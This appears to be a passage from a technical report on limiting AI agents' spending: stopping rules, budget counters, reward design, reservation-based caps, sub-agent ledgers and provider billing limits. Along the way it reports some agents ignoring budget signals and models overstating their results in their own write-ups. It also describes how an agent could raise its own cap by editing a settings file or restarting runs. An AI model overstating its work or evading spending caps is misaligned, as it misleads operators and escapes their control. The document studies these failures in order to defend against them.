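Stopping after repeated failures requires an agent to notice that success has become unlikely. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. The researchers recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed it and asked the same model at every turn to estimate how much more budget it needed or to declare the task impossible.

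On runs that ended in failure, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Every model underestimated its remaining costs more often than it overestimated them.

Even these late judgments can reduce spending. Ending a run at the model's first estimate of "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify the loss depends on the value of a success. If each success is worth $20, losing three percentage points costs an average of $0.60 per run. If 40% of runs fail and stopping early saves half their cost, the policy is worthwhile only when a failed run costs more than $3. The threshold would be higher in practice because the reported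 savings leave out the cost of asking the model for an estimate at every turn.

### Showing an agent its remaining budget

A visible budget can change an agent's behaviour, though the change varies by model and is not always an improvement. The best result comes from *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave search agents a running count of the calls they had used and had left, with brief advice on using them. On a set of difficult web-research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% correctly with the counter and a limit of 10 calls per tool. Without the counter, it needed a limit of 100 to reach 12.6%. The version with the counter cost 6.8 cents per question, 31% less than the 9.9 cents without it.

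With the counter, the agent used more of its allowance. At the same limit of 10 calls, its cost rose from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question and its accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, so each additional correct answer cost about 64 cents.

Later experiments are less encouraging. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 304 tasks in which every action has a price, such as 18 units for a local search or 260 for an automated deep-research tool. For 115 of the questions, the agent had to buy deep research to find the answer, at a total cost of about 322 units per question. GPT-5.4 did so for none of them with a budget of 202 units, and for only one with 370 and three with 644, although both of those budgets covered the cost.

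Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes bought deep research when a cheap search would have been enough. It did so on 1.4% of 72 such questions under the two smaller budgets and on 19.4% under the largest. A budget limits an agent's spending without indicating what a better answer is worth, so an agent can easily treat a generous limit as a reason to buy more.

### Training agents to stay within a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) examined whether training agents to adapt to a budget works better than only showing them the budget. They used two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to carry out requests across simulated apps. At every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining budget, measured in steps, tokens or API calls.

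Before this training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. With 36 steps allowed, it completed 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller model completed 19%. Training on task success alone raised these figures, but compliance remained weak even though the agents received the same budget information. This is a fairly direct test of an objective that gives money zero weight, since such an objective gives an agent no reason to limit its costs even when it can see them.

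Penalties for overspending worked better. The researchers compared eleven training objectives by how far each fell short, on average, of the best result at each budget.

| Training reward | Average shortfall in success within budget |
|---|---|
| Penalties for how often and how far the agent overspends | 2.9 points |
| No reward for a success that exceeds the budget | 3.3 points |
| A reward of −1 for any overspending | 6.0 points |
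| Training runs end as soon as the budget is gone | 7.6 points |

The −1 reward generally produced the best compliance, but the agents succeeded less often, possibly because they became hesitant near the limit. Letting training runs continue past the budget worked better than cutting them off, since the agents could learn from what they did after overspending.

The agents economised on whatever the researchers limited. With only ten steps, the better-trained agents made about 1.9 API calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32 steps. That is sensible if steps are scarce, but it saves little for an operator who pays for each API call. The training budget should therefore be measured in the same units the operator is billed for.

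The trained behaviour carried over to budgets and tasks that the agents had not seen, which makes it more useful than a memorised limit. But no training objective achieved full compliance at every budget, so a trained agent still needs a cap enforced by its host. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs no retraining, where a planning layer predicts whether future tool calls will serve the agent's purpose within a fixed budget.

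### Choosing tools before the run

Another approach limits the tools available before an agent starts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, begin with an existing list of tools ranked by relevance and train a small program to decide how far down the list to go. A set of tools earns 1 if it contains everything the task needs and 0 otherwise, minus λ times the tools' total cost. For a choice between stopping and adding one more tool, their rule is to continue when

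(V_next − V_now) / c ≥ λ

where V is the expected value of the task with a given set of tools and c is the cost of the next one. This is the stopping rule again, with λ converting money into task value.

Some tools are useful only in combination, so the training compares stopping at each point with the best result from any longer list. It also gives more weight to errors that would lose more value. The evaluation covered 1,343 tasks in five domains. In live tests on retail customer service, the agent received an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, or 37% fewer, and its success rate was comparable.

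When costs had a low weight, a simpler method, a carefully tuned cutoff on each tool's relevance per unit of cost, did nearly as well as the learned method. The learned method had a clearer advantage when costs had more weight. Neither method can end a retry loop, because tool selection happens before the first result and an agent can call one permitted tool a thousand times. A shorter list of permitted tools does reduce the number of services that could receive the user's data.

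### Scoring agents on cost

Researchers used to report an agent's accuracy without its cost, which made expensive designs look better than they were. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues compared published coding agents with simple alternatives, such as asking the same model again whenever its program failed the example tests. The simple methods matched the elaborate agents on a standard set of programming problems. Among systems with similar accuracy, costs differed by almost a factor of a hundred. The models tested are now old, but the same comparison is still worth making before paying for a complicated agent.

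More recent evaluations report spending beside the score, and some subtract for it. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent has to build a customer-service agent that stays within a budget for each conversation. The final score is

S = max(0, success rate − overspend)

where overspend is the average cost per conversation divided by the budget, minus 1, or zero if the average is within budget. A service that costs 20% too much therefore loses 20 percentage points.

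Twenty-one builds exceeded the budget, and the penalty reduced ten otherwise positive scores to zero. In one case, the coding agent's tests repeatedly showed a success rate of 0.49 and spending at three times the budget. Every test result included the penalty, but the agent submitted the design anyway and scored zero.

Underspending was more common. The six combinations of model and coding software produced services that used between 38% and 76% of the budget on average, while an expert's reference designs used 96%. The best of the six passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for the reference designs, though the expert knew the correct policies in advance. Unspent money earns no credit in the scoring, so these builds gave up possible improvements for no benefit.

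*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents spend a limited budget on a large task. Agents had to label millions of items with 5 million tokens, which was far too few for a separate model call on each item. They had to find a method that used fewer tokens, such as training a small model or writing a program. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. All of the agents could check their remaining budget. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that soon used it up by making thousands of paid calls.

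The results also show that a small gain can be expensive. Claude Opus 5 closed 42% of the gap between an uninformative answer and a perfect one, for an average of $29. GLM 5.3 Flash closed 39% for 81 cents. The extra 3.4 points therefore cost about $8.30 each. As in the 2024 comparison, a simple alternative did well. A fixed script that trained a small model with the same number of tokens beat 31 of the 60 agent runs.

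A low average cost can also be misleading, because an agent that gives up early spends little. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, GPT-5.4 had the lowest average cost of the three models that used the priced tools directly, at 97 units per task. But it succeeded on only 3.9% of tasks, so it spent nearly 2,500 units per success. Claude Sonnet spent 207 units per task but succeeded on 24%, or about 860 units per success. Cost per success is usually more useful to an operator, if the successes are equally valuable.

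### Two cases of large spending

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes an attempt to have two models invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

That is a poor return, but it does not prove that starting the search was a mistake. If a successful method were worth $1 million, a $5,000 search would be worth trying at any chance of success above 0.5%. Deciding when to stop is harder, and the totals don't help because they combine early experiments with late ones. An operator would need to know how much the last $1,000 of spending improved the results. The models' own write-ups would have been a poor source for this because they overstated the results.

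Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, had a much larger bill of $1.3 million for one month of Codex use. It would reportedly have been about $300,000 without the faster mode, which puts the price of speed at roughly $1 million. The stopping rule applies to upgrades as well as calls, so the faster mode was worth buying only if the time it saved was worth the extra $1 million. If it saved 2,000 hours of people's time, it cost $500 an hour. That might be reasonable just before an important deadline, but it would be hard to justify for agents working overnight with nobody waiting for the results. The DN42 agent similarly paid for speed with its oversized servers, though no number of servers could have finished its scan.

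### When stopping early is the mistake

A strict stopping rule loses some solutions. In the $20 example, the agent gives up on 17% of the tasks it could have solved. The loss is worth accepting on average, but it will look like an error whenever someone later solves one of those tasks with one more attempt.

Some agents do much better when they can spend more. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit the token limit and let them continue past it. On a task that involved detecting machine-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, higher than when it judged documents one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on another task. But most of the gap between the agents' solutions and their ordinary performance remained, and the agents had chosen to end 39 of the original 60 runs, some with very poor results. Lamb and colleagues likewise found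 that success generally rose with spending when they did not enforce the budget.

Agents can also spend too little. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two runs in which agents had six days to answer a research question. The agents could monitor their spending and were told to use the budget, but each left more than half of it unspent. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they used $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available, and expert reviewers rejected both papers. Spending more might not have saved the papers, because the agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and did not return to them.

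Falling prices make more attempts worthwhile. If each attempt in the $20 example cost 10 cents instead of $1, the agent should continue until it had failed twelve times, which would cost only $1.20 in total. Prices for using models have been falling quickly, so a limit on attempts that made sense last year may now be too low. For work that isn't urgent, falling prices can also be a reason to postpone an expensive search.

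### Why the person paying has to set the value

The person paying set the $20 value in the example, and a different value would change the decision. If the task were worth $5, even the first attempt would have an expected gain of only $0.75, so the agent should not start. If it were worth $200, the agent should stop after twelve failures. The agent's skill and the price of an attempt are the same in each case, and the agent could not work out the right value from the task itself.

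Real buyers differ by much more than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. Their employer sells the agents and doesn't pay its own list prices. A small firm that copied this level of spending would be relying on another organisation's judgment of what the agents are worth.

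An agent is badly placed to decide how much a further gain is worth. It does not pay for the calls, and if it is scored only on quality, it can justify any call by setting that value high. It may overstate how much the last call helped, as Epoch AI's experience suggests. The supplier of a paid tool also benefits from more calls.

The payer can instead set a value before the run, based on what a person would charge for the same work or what a delay would cost. For work that improves by degrees, such as a report or a piece of software, the payer can set a price per unit of quality, measured by a test that the agent cannot alter. An operator who would pay $2 for each additional point should turn down the 3.4 points that cost $8.30 each, while one who would pay $10 should buy them. These values will sometimes be wrong, and the estimated chance of success will be wrong more often, so the host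 also needs a hard cap that does not depend on any of them.

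## Setting a spending cap that acts before the money is spent

A paid call can't be undone once the provider has processed it, so the host has to apply the cap before sending it. Many tools add up the cost after each response and block the next call only once the total has passed the limit, after the run has already overspent. The host can instead reserve the most that the next call could cost, and refuse the call if that amount would take the run past its cap.

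### Reserving, sending and settling

The host calculates the reservation, r, from the prompt it is about to send:

r = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price + fixed fees

The host can estimate the input cost from the prompt it has already assembled. The answer's length isn't known in advance, but the host can send a maximum length with the request and reserve the price of an answer that long. Fixed fees include those for web searches.

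Let B be the cap, S the amount the run has already spent and H the amount held for calls still in progress. The host sends the call only if

S + H + r ≤ B

and adds r to H in the same step. When the response arrives, the host adds the actual charge to S and takes r off H, which frees the difference for later calls. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, S + H never exceeds B.

For example, a run with a $2.00 cap has spent $1.70 and has no other calls in progress. Its next prompt is 60,000 tokens long. Input costs $3 per million tokens, and output costs $15 per million.

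| Output limit | Input cost | Highest output cost | Reservation | Spent plus reserved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | $0.18 | $0.12 | $0.30 | $2.00 | Send |
| 10,000 tokens | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.33 | $2.03 | Refuse |

With the higher limit, the host refuses the call even though the answer might have been short enough to fit. The host could instead set the limit from the remaining balance. After $0.18 for the input, $0.12 is left, which buys exactly 8,000 output tokens. Microsoft's cost-control system, TokenOps, similarly limits the output or halts the run if the worst-case cost of a call would exceed the balance. A very low limit can waste money, though, because the provider still charges for an answer that is cut off.

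If the host sends the call with the 8,000-token limit and the model writes only 2,000 tokens, the actual charge is $0.21. The host releases $0.09 and records $1.91 as spent. The next prompt will have at least 62,000 tokens, and its input alone will cost $0.186. That is more than the $0.09 left, so the host will refuse the call whatever the output limit, and the run will end with that amount unspent.

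These figures assume no prompt caching. With caching on, the host should still reserve the price of a cache miss. At Anthropic's storage rate of 1.25 times the normal price, the 60,000 input tokens could cost $0.225, bringing the reservation to $0.345. The host would then refuse the call, even though it would probably have cost far less.

The host also needs a rule for calls that fail. If it can confirm that a call never started, it can release the whole reservation. But if the connection drops after the host sends the request, the provider may have done the work and charged for it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent-control runtime that counts such a call at its full reservation unless a better measurement is available. This makes retry loops safer, because a host that treated every timeout as free would record no spending while the provider billed for each attempt.

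### Checking afterwards, or counting steps

Khan compared reservations with five controls already in use, on a retry loop modelled on a case from the catalog of overruns. Three were step limits in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The other two were LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to model providers and counts their cost, and a callback added to LangGraph. Both tracked dollars but checked them after each call. With a cap of $0.02 on Claude Sonnet 4, all five controls overshot in all 30 runs, while Khan's own library, which reserves money before each call, never did.

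Khan repeated the comparison with other models and a cap of about half a cent. The table gives average spending as a share of that cap.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, step limit of 20 | 118% | 881% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% |
| LangGraph with a cost check after each call | 116% | 168% |
| LiteLLM, cost check after each call | 105% | 168% |
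| Khan's library, reservation before each call | 12% | 0% |

The same limit of five iterations kept CrewAI under the cap with one model but let it spend almost fourteen times the cap with the other. The two controls that tracked dollars did much better because each could exceed the cap by only one call. With a $2.00 cap and $0.30 calls, the overshoot is at most 15%, which many operators could accept for a single agent making one call at a time.

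The low figures for Khan's library do not represent savings, because the cap was so small that on Claude Haiku 4.5 even the first reservation exceeded it and the agent did no work. In separate runs without a cap, the same model stopped on its own after spending 66% of the cap amount. A cap has to be several times larger than a typical reservation to separate normal runs from runaway ones.

Most of these runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so 30 identical results are closer to one observation than to 30. Better evidence comes from 160 runs at four temperature settings, in which the library never exceeded its cap or wrongly refused a call.

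### The price of a safe estimate

The cap holds only if each reservation is at least as large as the actual charge. Khan notes that the input estimate must therefore not be too low, the provider must respect the output limit and report usage truthfully, and its prices must stay the same during the run.

A quick way to estimate input tokens is to count the bytes in the whole request, since a token normally covers at least one byte. But providers can add their own text, such as expanded tool descriptions. Khan doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models because the byte count could be too low by a factor of 1.88 when tool descriptions were deeply nested. When Khan tried a cruder estimator in a Python simulation, spending on Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded the half-cent cap by 68%, even with a check before every call.

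Safe estimates tie up more money than the calls use. Khan puts the default reservations at four to six times the actual cost. An adaptive version of the estimator lowers the median to 2.1 times with no added delay. Counting tokens exactly brings reservations within about 10% of the actual cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or roughly one and a half to three minutes to a run of a hundred calls.

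For one agent working step by step, large reservations do little harm, because each lasts only as long as its call. If calls cost $0.05 and the host reserves $0.30 for each, a run capped at $2.00 gets 35 calls instead of 40. Large reservations restrict parallel work more. Ten sub-agents calling at once would need $3.00 in reservations for $0.50 worth of calls, so the host could admit only six of them under the same cap. The other four should wait for the first calls to settle. The host needs to refuse a call outright only when the money left after actual spending, ignoring other calls' reservations, is less than the call's own reservation.

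Khan's test with Rig, a framework for building agents in the programming language Rust, gives an idea of the loss in practice. Given 40 small tasks and a spending cap of $0.05, the host served 22 tasks and refused 18. It spent $0.0404, leaving 19% of the cap unused.

A reservation can be too small for a reasoning model, because the model generates hidden reasoning before its visible answer and providers bill for it. Khan reports that this reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible text and treats it as outside the output limit. If the model in the $2.00 example generated 20,000 hidden tokens and a full 8,000-token answer, the call would cost $0.60, twice its reservation. Whether an output limit includes hidden reasoning depends on the provider's interface, so an operator should check the definition for each model and compare a test call with the bill. Khan recommends using the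 provider's own limit on reasoning first, with the reservation as a second layer.

Releasing unused money also depends on the provider's usage reports. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the real usage, and 666 exceeded the cap. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the host's total with the true bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%. If a report is missing or doubtful, the host can count the full reservation as spent. This wastes part of the cap but avoids relying on the report.

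### Choosing the amount

A cap should let normal runs finish and keep the loss from a runaway run affordable. The best guide is a log of what successful runs of the same kind have cost. The average is a poor cap because these costs are often uneven, with many cheap runs and a few expensive but legitimate ones.

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 successful runs, half cost less than $0.40, 99% cost less than $2.00, and the most expensive cost $3.50. A $2.00 cap would have stopped about ten of them. Raising the cap to $3.50 would let those ten finish, for at most $15 in extra spending. It would also let each runaway run spend another $1.50, or $30 in total if there are 20 runaway runs for every 1,000 successful ones. The operator would therefore pay up to $45 more to complete ten more tasks, which is worthwhile if each task is worth more than $4.50.

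The cap also has to leave room for the last reservation. If the final call of the $3.50 run cost $0.05 but the host reserved $0.30 for it, the run would need a cap of at least $3.75 to finish.

For a new agent, which has no log, Vaughan's *Token Budget Overruns*, a post on a blog about Codex, suggests starting with a limit of twice the expected maximum, watching how much spending actually varies for two weeks, and then tightening the limit. Once a cap stops the longest runs, the log no longer records what they would have cost. The operator should therefore record every refusal and let a sample of the stopped runs continue, to find out whether more money would have produced a result.

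Different tasks need different caps, since a cap that suits a research task could let a simple file conversion loop for hours. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) also links the budget to an agent's authority, so that each level of autonomy has its own budget, permitted tools and required checks. Some operators may prefer to release money in stages as a run makes progress, which works only if neither the agent nor its tools can fake that progress.

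The agent's own forecast is a weak basis for the cap. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.35 between how well models performed and how well they estimated their budgets, so a more capable model does not necessarily estimate its budget more accurately.

### Limits on calls, time and tokens

The payer cares about money, but the host can enforce a dollar limit only where it knows the price. If someone adds a model without entering its price, the host may count the calls as free. A token limit still works in that case. It also suits models that an operator runs on its own hardware, where individual calls have no price.

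A limit on the number of calls stops loops that are too cheap to reach the dollar cap. If each call costs a hundredth of a cent, an agent can make 20,000 calls before it spends $2.00, which is enough to overload a small service. Even a few hundred calls can cause damage if they change live records, as the accounting agent's calls could.

A time limit caps spending on anything that costs money while the agent is idle, such as a rented server. The host can reserve the server's hourly price multiplied by the longest rental it will allow, but must then shut the server down when that time is up. It also has to stop processes that hang, since they may never make another call that the host could refuse.

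*Agent libOS* keeps separate accounts for calls, processing time, memory and data read or written. Before each request to a model, it reserves one call and the maximum permitted number of tokens. Its budgets limit how much permitted work an agent can do, but they don't grant permission for that work, so having money left doesn't make an unvetted endpoint any safer to use.

### Caps per call, run, user and month

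A dollar cap can apply to a single call, a whole run, one user's runs or everything an organisation spends in a month. The amounts in this table are only examples.

| Scope | Example cap | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | $0.30 | An oversized prompt or answer | A long loop of small calls |
| One run | $2.00 | Loops and sub-agents within a task | Many runs with the same fault |
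| One user, per day | $40 | Repeated runs and heavy personal use | Moderate spending by many users |
| Organisation, per month | $5,000 | The total bill | One run using everyone's money |

A run cap is the most useful of these against a runaway agent, but it doesn't limit total spending if new runs keep starting. If a scheduler starts a run every five minutes and a fault makes each one loop until it reaches its $2.00 cap, the bill comes to $576 a day. The $40 daily limit would stop the spending after 20 runs, in less than two hours.

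A monthly cap checked only against the bill cannot stop a runaway run, because the total is known only afterwards. Microsoft makes this argument about monthly caps in general, but a host can also enforce one with reservations. Even then, one run could use up everything left for the month. At the accounting agent's rate of $833 a minute, $5,000 would last six minutes, and everyone else's agents would then have to stop until the next month or until somebody raised the cap. A provider's account limit is a useful last barrier, though customers have sometimes spent past theirs.

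To enforce a run cap, the host has to match each call to its run. Many gateways total spending by account key, team or project instead. Totals kept by key split the cost of a run that uses two keys and combine the costs of runs that share one. TokenOps attaches a run identifier to every call, including calls from sub-agents in other processes, so it can add up the cost of the whole run.

### Sharing a cap among sub-agents

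A cap can fail when an agent delegates work, even if every sub-agent obeys it. Suppose the main agent has $6 left, starts three sub-agents and tells each the balance. If each keeps its own count, each can spend $6, for a total of $18. Giving each sub-agent a $2 share limits the total to $6 regardless of when they make their calls.

Microsoft found this fault in its own test system. A research agent and a summarizing agent ran in separate processes under a $2 cap per run, and each process counted only its own spending. Together they could have spent $4, yet the system passed every test. Microsoft moved the count into one ledger that both agents read and update.

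Even with a shared ledger, sub-agents can check the same balance before any of them records its spending, which is the race condition in the catalog's delegation cases. Khan tested this with three sub-agents calling Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Some versions of the test reserved 31 units before each call. Khan ran each version 30 times.

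| Version | Cap | Calls admitted out of 3 | Average spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python, shared balance with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust, separate shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, separate shares, larger cap | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |

A lock makes each sub-agent finish checking the balance and reserving from it before another can start. The three disciplined versions never overshot. Neither did a fifth version, which used a lock in Rust, though Khan ran it with a much shorter prompt.

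The safe versions did less work under the 60-unit cap. With the lock, only one sub-agent could reserve 31 units at a time, so the host refused the other two. With separate shares, each sub-agent had 20 units, less than the 31 needed for a call, so none could start. At 100 units, the shares were large enough and all three calls went through.

Giving each sub-agent its own share of the budget is simple to enforce but can leave money with a sub-agent that doesn't need it. A common pool avoids that but may give more to whichever sub-agent calls first. In the Rig test, four sub-agents sharing $0.05 made 11, 4, 6 and 2 successful calls before the pool ran out. Khan's library allows a compromise, in which a sub-agent receives a share and returns what it hasn't used.

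The library also prevents some programming mistakes. Khan uses Rust's ability to give a value a single owner, so a program that copies a budget, or spends from it after handing it over, will not compile. The library still enforces the cap at run time, by ordinary subtraction. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did just as well, with no overshoots in 30 runs. Most of the catalog's cases come from Python frameworks, so a lock is the more practical remedy for most developers.

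Neither the lock nor the single-owner rule works across separate processes or machines. Sub-agents running that way need a shared store that checks and reserves budget in one operation. If sub-agents can start others, the store also has to charge each cost to every agent above the one that incurred it. *Agent libOS* does this, so a sub-agent cannot get around its parent's limit by delegating further.

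### TokenOps and the Codex run budget

TokenOps wraps the function that an agent uses to call a model. Before each call, the wrapper checks the run's spending and allows, changes or refuses the call. Afterwards, it records the actual cost. The wrapper decides by ten fixed rules, without a language model, because Microsoft does not want the agent deciding whether to stop itself.

TokenOps's rules are meant to redirect a run before halting it, since stopping a legitimate run is itself a failure. At about 80% of the budget, one rule switches the agent to a cheaper model and instructs it to answer from what it already has. If the agent continues, another rule shortens the output of calls that might exceed the remaining budget, and at the cap the run halts. Other rules respond to oversized tool output, malformed tool calls, too many simultaneous calls and actions that keep producing the same result.

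With TokenOps, average spending in 27 test runs fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft compared TokenOps with no cost control, so the results do not separate the effect of the cap from that of cheaper models and shorter prompts. They also do not show whether the answers stayed as good, and Microsoft acknowledges that the system cannot determine whether the spending produced a correct answer.

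The default settings reopen part of the delegation gap. Each process checks a local copy of the run's total and updates the shared ledger just after the call. This avoids a network delay, but if five processes have local copies showing $0.30 left, each could make a $0.30 call, for a total of $1.50. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip. An operator with agents in several processes should use the stricter setting and test it by making two simultaneous calls when the remaining budget covers only one.

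Codex has a softer run budget. The operator sets a limit in tokens, and Codex reminds the model of the budget, by default each time it has used another 10%. Tech Dev Notes' release-tracker entry *Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.2* (2026) dates the feature's introduction to June 18, 2026. OpenAI's sample configuration file, *示例配置*, describes it as under development and off by default.

By default, input and output tokens count equally, so at the prices in the $2.00 example, a limit of 100,000 tokens could allow anywhere from $0.30 to $1.50 in spending. Operators can fix this by weighting tokens by price, as Vaughan also advises. If output costs five times as much as input, each output token counts as 5 and each input token as 1, and a $2.00 cap becomes about 667,000 weighted tokens. However, one pair of weights cannot fit two models with different price ratios, and the count leaves out any fees that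 outside services charge.

*Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex charges the budget only when a response is complete, and that calls already in progress finish before the run stops. The possible overshoot therefore depends on how many agents are working at once. The sample file allows six sub-agents besides the main one. If all seven started a 68,000-token call when the total stood at 99,000, a run with a 100,000-token limit would end at 575,000. Allowing fewer simultaneous sub-agents reduces the overshoot, but a strict cap requires reserving tokens before each call.

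### What the agent should do at the cap

If a refused call interrupts a task, the agent should save its work, report what is unfinished and ask whether to continue. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes similar behaviour for goals, which are objectives Codex pursues over many turns. When a goal's budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarize its progress and any obstacles, and name the next useful step. The guide also distinguishes reaching the budget from completing the goal. Any program that receives the agent's output must make the same distinction, or it may treat a half-finished report as final.

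Writing the summary also costs money. In the $2.00 example, a closing call with 60,000 tokens of history and a 1,000-token summary would cost $0.195. The host could stop ordinary calls at $1.80 and reserve $0.20 for the summary, increasing the reserve as the history grows. It could instead assemble a plainer report from its own log without calling a model. Either way, the agent should save files as it works, because it may not get another turn.

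Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt. If a spending cap stops an agent after it has moved half the records from one database to another, both could be left unusable. Before such a task begins, the host can reserve enough money for all of it, including the cost of undoing it, and refuse to start if the remaining budget is too small.

The agent must not be able to raise its own cap. In Codex, the model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it, or change its status when the budget runs out. TokenOps blocks all calls in a halted run until an operator resumes it. If the limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the agent can change it with one shell command. An agent may also get a fresh allowance by starting a new run, or by resuming an old one after the host has lost the running total. The host should keep the limit and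 the total where the agent cannot write, and charge restarted work to the original cap.

An agent that requests more money should state what the run has spent, what it has produced, what the agent would do next and how much that would cost. The person reviewing the request can then apply the stopping rule to the extra amount. Since the models that Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated their remaining costs, the reviewer should approve a fixed additional amount and leave the cap in place. If nobody is available to decide, the run should stay stopped.

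## Provider limits and alerts: what they stop and how late

A cap inside the host covers only the calls that go through the host. It can't stop someone using a stolen key, a script that contacts the provider directly, or a rented server that keeps running after the agent has finished. Model and cloud providers can see all of this usage, and most now offer their own limits and alerts. An operator most needs to know whether a control refuses further calls and how old its spending data is.

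### What each provider offers

The table compares the main controls at four providers. Anomaly detection means looking for spending that departs from an account's usual pattern.

| Control | Refuses further calls? | Age of its data | Calls already in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | No | No figure given | Continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Yes | No figure given, but not instantaneous | Not specified |
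| Anthropic monthly spend limit | Yes | No figure given | Not specified |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Yes, for four services | Minutes; around 10 for Gemini caps set in AI Studio | Finish, and the customer pays |
| AWS Budgets | Only through an action the customer sets up | Usually 8 to 12 hours between updates | Continue |
| AWS Cost Anomaly Detection | No | Up to 24 hours | Continue |

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, the company rejects requests after a customer reaches their monthly limit only if the customer has also turned on "Enforce a hard limit". The limit can apply to one project or a whole organization, and a little extra usage may get through before it takes full effect.

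OpenAI has changed this control before. Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly cap for each project because, according to the settings page, OpenAI would reject requests above it. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* later wrote that the cap used to stop requests slightly above the limit but had since disappeared. That is one user's account, but it is a good reason to retest a limit from time to time, using a small project and a cap of a few dollars.

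Anthropic caps monthly spending for most customers. Its *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the three standard tiers. Customers can set a lower limit for the whole organization or for a workspace, a separate area for one team or project. A limit on the default workspace may not cover all usage, including agents hosted by Anthropic, so operators who use those agents should rely on the organization's limit. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes daily and weekly caps for individual developers.

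Both companies can report a spending limit with error code 429, the same code they use when a program sends requests too quickly. Many hosts wait and retry when they get this code. If a spending limit caused the error, every retry will fail until the limit resets, which could be weeks away, and the agent may keep paying for a rented server until then. The host should read the more detailed code that comes with the error and end the run if it shows a spending limit.

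Google Cloud's caps cover the Gemini API, its agent platform and two services for running programs. Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that storage and rented servers stay active and keep incurring charges after a cap takes effect. Also, once someone lifts a cap manually, it won't take effect again that month unless they raise its amount, so an administrator who lifts a cap to restore a service may leave it uncapped for weeks.

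AWS Budgets can send alerts and also act on them, for example by applying a policy that stops an account from creating new resources. AWS sends each alert about actual spending only once per budget period, so a team that dismissed its 80% alert on the tenth of the month won't get it again if an agent starts overspending on the twentieth. According to AWS, Cost Anomaly Detection needs 10 days of history for a new service, so it is little help during an agent's first tests. AWS (2025) made detection faster by comparing rolling 24-hour periods, but the billing data can still be a day old.

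AWS announced a stricter control, Amazon Bedrock Gateway, in December 2026. Bedrock is the AWS service that gives customers access to models from many companies. According to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*, the gateway checks a dollar budget for each user, group or application before it passes a request to the model. CIOL reports in *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* that the gateway is still in gated preview, so most customers can't use it yet.

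Prepaid credit also works as a cap, unless the account refills automatically. According to Google's *Billing*, the company deducts Gemini usage from the balance in near real time and stops service at zero. A delay can push the balance below zero, and the customer then owes the difference. Most customers of Anthropic's API also prepay. Both companies offer automatic recharge, and Google lets customers set a monthly maximum for it, though manual purchases don't count toward that maximum.

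### What a billing delay costs

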